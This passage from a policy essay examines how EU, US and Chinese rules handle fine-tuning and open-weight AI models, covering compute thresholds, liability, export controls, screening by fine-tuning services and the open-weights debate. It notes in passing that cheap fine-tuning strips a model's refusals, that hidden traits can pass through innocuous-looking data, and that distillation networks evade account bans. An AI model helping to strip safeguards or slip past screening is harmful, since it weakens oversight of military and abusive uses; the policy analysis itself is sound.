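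The Commission set the threshold high so that not every business that adapts a model would take on a provider's duties, and it expected few modifications to reach it at first. It chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same dataset takes more computing, so a fixed number would be stricter for people who modify large models. These are reasonable grounds for assigning those duties, but they have little to do with danger, since a few hundred training steps can remove a model's refusals.

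A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including the new training data, and publish a summary of that data. Hickey considers this evidence the most revealing about an actor, but almost nobody who fine-tunes a model will have to provide it.

An army would not have to provide it in any case, because Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". A system sold to both hospitals and armies is still covered. The Act can therefore cover a civilian product but stop covering a copy once an army converts it for its own use, which is when a rival would most want to know about it.

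The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). It can demand information from a company, test its models, order it to recall one and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

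Mayer Brown describes a newer European ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies regardless of the computing involved. It covers anyone who markets a system for that purpose or without reasonable safeguards against it, and anyone who uses a system to make such images. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

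This ban can cover a 15-minute training run as easily as a huge one, so it fits the deepfake problem much better than the one-third threshold does. Courts may still have to decide how it applies to the thousands of small LoRA adapters that people share online, because the ban concerns AI systems and an adapter is only part of a model. The ban does not cover non-sexual deepfakes.

### Who answers for a small change

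The law firm Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that if a modifier below the threshold is not a provider, the original provider may have to answer for the modified model. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), Orrick notes an exception for modifiers who market the result under their own name.

Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that putting these duties on the original provider makes no sense, because it often won't know that anyone has fine-tuned its model. They give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech from 4chan. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot. Their argument is better than Orrick's for open-weight models, because Orrick's reading would make a company responsible for strangers' work that it can't see or stop.

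Hacker and Holweg also object to using computing as the only test. A small dataset can change a model's behaviour in unexpected and harmful ways, and some risky changes involve no training. But requiring full safety tests after every modification would overwhelm small companies. They therefore propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a brief review of what could go wrong, which they call consequence scanning. If the review found a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider however little computing it had used.

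Under this test, a manufacturer that fine-tuned a model on well-kept industrial data would normally have no new duties. A police force might have them even after a small amount of fine-tuning, because the new data could affect people's rights. The test would catch many more dangerous conversions than the Commission's test because it covers the data and the setting. But it works best for honest companies, because the modifier carries out the review, and someone building a model to attack networks would be unlikely to report the result.

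Hacker and Holweg suggest that providers keep a copy of each base model so that others can test it against the modified version. If the base model does not produce the harmful output, the modification is the likelier cause. Investigators make the same comparison when they subtract one model from another, but here it would help assign legal responsibility. Hacker and Holweg also argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability law, so that people it harms can claim compensation. The victim would still have to find out who modified the model.

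### Export controls on models and chips

Export controls traditionally cover goods that cross a border. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's dual-use regulation also cover software made specifically for weapons, but exempt software that is "generally available to the public". An open-weight base model is therefore exempt. A version fine-tuned to guide a missile might not be, but an army that downloads the base model and fine-tunes it at home has not exported anything.

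In January 2025 the United States went further and put export controls on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except those with published weights. That threshold was about 1,300 times the computing used for the 13-billion-weight model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) treats the withdrawal as a pause, while Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* calls it a rescission.

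The rule shared a weakness with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the same figure to decide which developers had to report to the government. Khlaaf and colleagues had already pointed out that almost no model had reached that figure by 2024, so the order missed the models that armed forces were adapting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

On 13 May 2025, BIS issued guidance that uses a very different test. A supplier may need a licence if it knows that an AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or another country under a US arms embargo (BIS, 2025). This applies to selling advanced chips to a cloud company that will train such a model, to Americans who help with the training, and to chips already sold abroad that are later put to this use.

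The guidance sets no minimum amount of computing, so one day of training on one chip could count. Very small datasets may not, because BIS defines training as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model, and pictures of 101 missile sites are hardly a large quantity. An American company that knowingly helped to train ChatBIT for PLA intelligence analysts might have needed a licence, but a Chinese team that fine-tunes on its own chips will not apply for one. A chatbot for army logistics seems to fall outside this guidance, though other US export rules may apply.

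China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies for export control on 16 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or programming interface. China would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

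The exemption makes sense, since no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But it also means the draft would have little effect on the cheap conversion of civilian models to military use. The South Korean developers of SALUTE built their military model on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and a foreign army could do the same with any Chinese model that is already public.

### What fine-tuning services can screen

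A company that fine-tunes closed models for customers normally sees both the base model and the fine-tuning data, while an export official or treaty inspector rarely sees both. The company can search the data for weapons or hacking material before training and test the model afterwards. The customer never receives the weights, so the company can also switch the model off.

European law may give such companies a reason to check. Under the Commission's guidelines, control over the weights can help decide who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through a programming interface. If the company counts as the modifier, the new version is part of its own model's life cycle, and its existing duties continue to apply, with no one-third threshold. A small fine-tuning run on the company's servers could therefore fall under the Act even if the same run on a rented chip would not.

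Screening fine-tuning data can catch only what the data reveals. If the PLA's War Research Institute had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on news reports, as it once considered, OpenAI could have read every example and reasonably taken the customer for a news agency or a bank. Radar pictures of civilian cars or summaries of ordinary computer code would look just as innocent. In one experiment described earlier, a model learned to prefer cats from only sequences of numbers, which no reader would have flagged. Harmless datasets can also weaken a model's refusals, so a company that checks only the data will miss some of the damage.

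Knowing who the customer is would help, but customers can lie about their identity. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. These customers were collecting a model's answers. Fine-tuning would probably require fewer accounts, and the company could study the dataset each one uploaded. A buyer could still hide by splitting a project between accounts or using a front company.

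The most serious military users are the least likely to upload secret data to a foreign company. Screening probably works best against amateurs and careless criminals, and anyone it turns away can use an open-weight model instead.

### The dispute over open weights

No company can screen the fine-tuning of a model that anyone can download, so some people want to stop developers from releasing weights. A 2024 report commissioned by the US government proposed this, according to The Decoder. Supporters have a reasonable case because removing a model's refusals costs a few dollars, developers can't recall a released file, and people have already shared tens of thousands of image models altered to depict celebrities.

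More than 200 organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July that defends open weights. Signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and EdgeRunner. They admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that open models let small companies and universities build on advanced AI, reduce dependence on a few suppliers and give defenders tools as capable as those of cyberattackers. They add that outsiders can find faults in open models, while closed ones may fail or be breached without anyone outside noticing. Many signatories sell chips, computing or products that benefit from open models, so their view of the economic gains warrants some caution.

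The research argument has good support. Outside teams used open weights to develop and test most of the methods for tracing models, and American and British officials could test Kimi K3 without asking China for access. Traceability is also only partly lost. An investigator with a copy of a converted model can often match it to a public base model, which would be impossible if the base model were secret. But the company has no record of who fine-tuned the model or on what data.

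Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that keeping weights secret would achieve much, because attackers can extract training data and copy a closed model's behaviour by sending it questions. They are right that keeping a model closed doesn't prevent military use, as the Pentagon's contracts show. But they go too far in calling the debate over publishing weights futile. A download gives the user the whole model at once, while distillation reproduces only some of its abilities, needs continued access and can leave records with the provider.

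The availability of substitutes is a stronger argument against national restrictions. ChatBIT's developers used an American base model, but PLA researchers have since been able to use DeepSeek and Qwen. If the United States banned American companies from publishing weights, foreign armies would lose little as long as Chinese models of similar quality remained free. Another article in Just Security warns that a policy of denying AI to adversaries could end with the United States blocking all access to its own models.

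This argument is weaker for a model far ahead of every open alternative, because no substitute exists yet. OpenAI was right to compare a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss with the Chinese models already available. If that version had been much more capable than they were, their existence would have been a poor reason to release gpt-oss. Each developer could cite the last release to justify the next if existing models were reason enough to release a much more capable one, and the capability available to everyone would keep rising.

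### Rules that depend on the end use

End-use rules avoid the main mistake of a compute threshold because they apply to cheap conversions as well as expensive ones. Their weakness is that a chip supplier usually lacks evidence of what the customer is doing. It knows the customer's name, address and payment details, but usually not what is in the training data. BIS forbids suppliers to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid finding out, and lists warning signs they should look for. However, a front company renting one chip for a day may show none of these signs.

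BIS can restrict what suppliers may export to a foreign organisation by putting it on the Entity List. This does not require proof, only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the organisation threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Just Security describes this as a relatively low bar. In the inspector's example, the labelled images of armoured vehicles should easily be enough to meet it, but the choice of a general open-weight model should not.

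A low bar catches more real military projects, but also more civilian laboratories that hold a standard radar dataset or fine-tune models for safety research. BIS increases the risk to civilian laboratories by warning that it may list foreign parties for training models that "could support" military intelligence, even if they have broken no rule. Nearly any good language model could summarise intercepted messages, so if officials read "could support" broadly, they will be judging a model's capabilities again and will have difficulty telling civilian developers from military ones.

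In January 2025 BIS listed Zhipu AI for advancing China's military modernisation. NORINCO's inventors had based their intelligence system on Zhipu's ChatGLM. The listing can make it harder for Zhipu to buy American chips for its next model, but it doesn't affect the copies of ChatGLM that the PLA and others already have. It also hurts Zhipu's civilian customers.

Khlaaf and colleagues would rather restrict data. They note that American arms-export law already covers some military information, and suggest explicit limits on supplying data for AI systems used in intelligence, surveillance and command. This proposal comes closest to Hickey's view that fine-tuning data is the most revealing input. Such limits could work for material that one government holds, such as satellite images or the battlefield footage that Ukraine keeps inside its own system, but they would not have stopped ChatBIT,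 whose developers collected their dialogues online, or SALUTE, which used American military doctrine that anyone can download.
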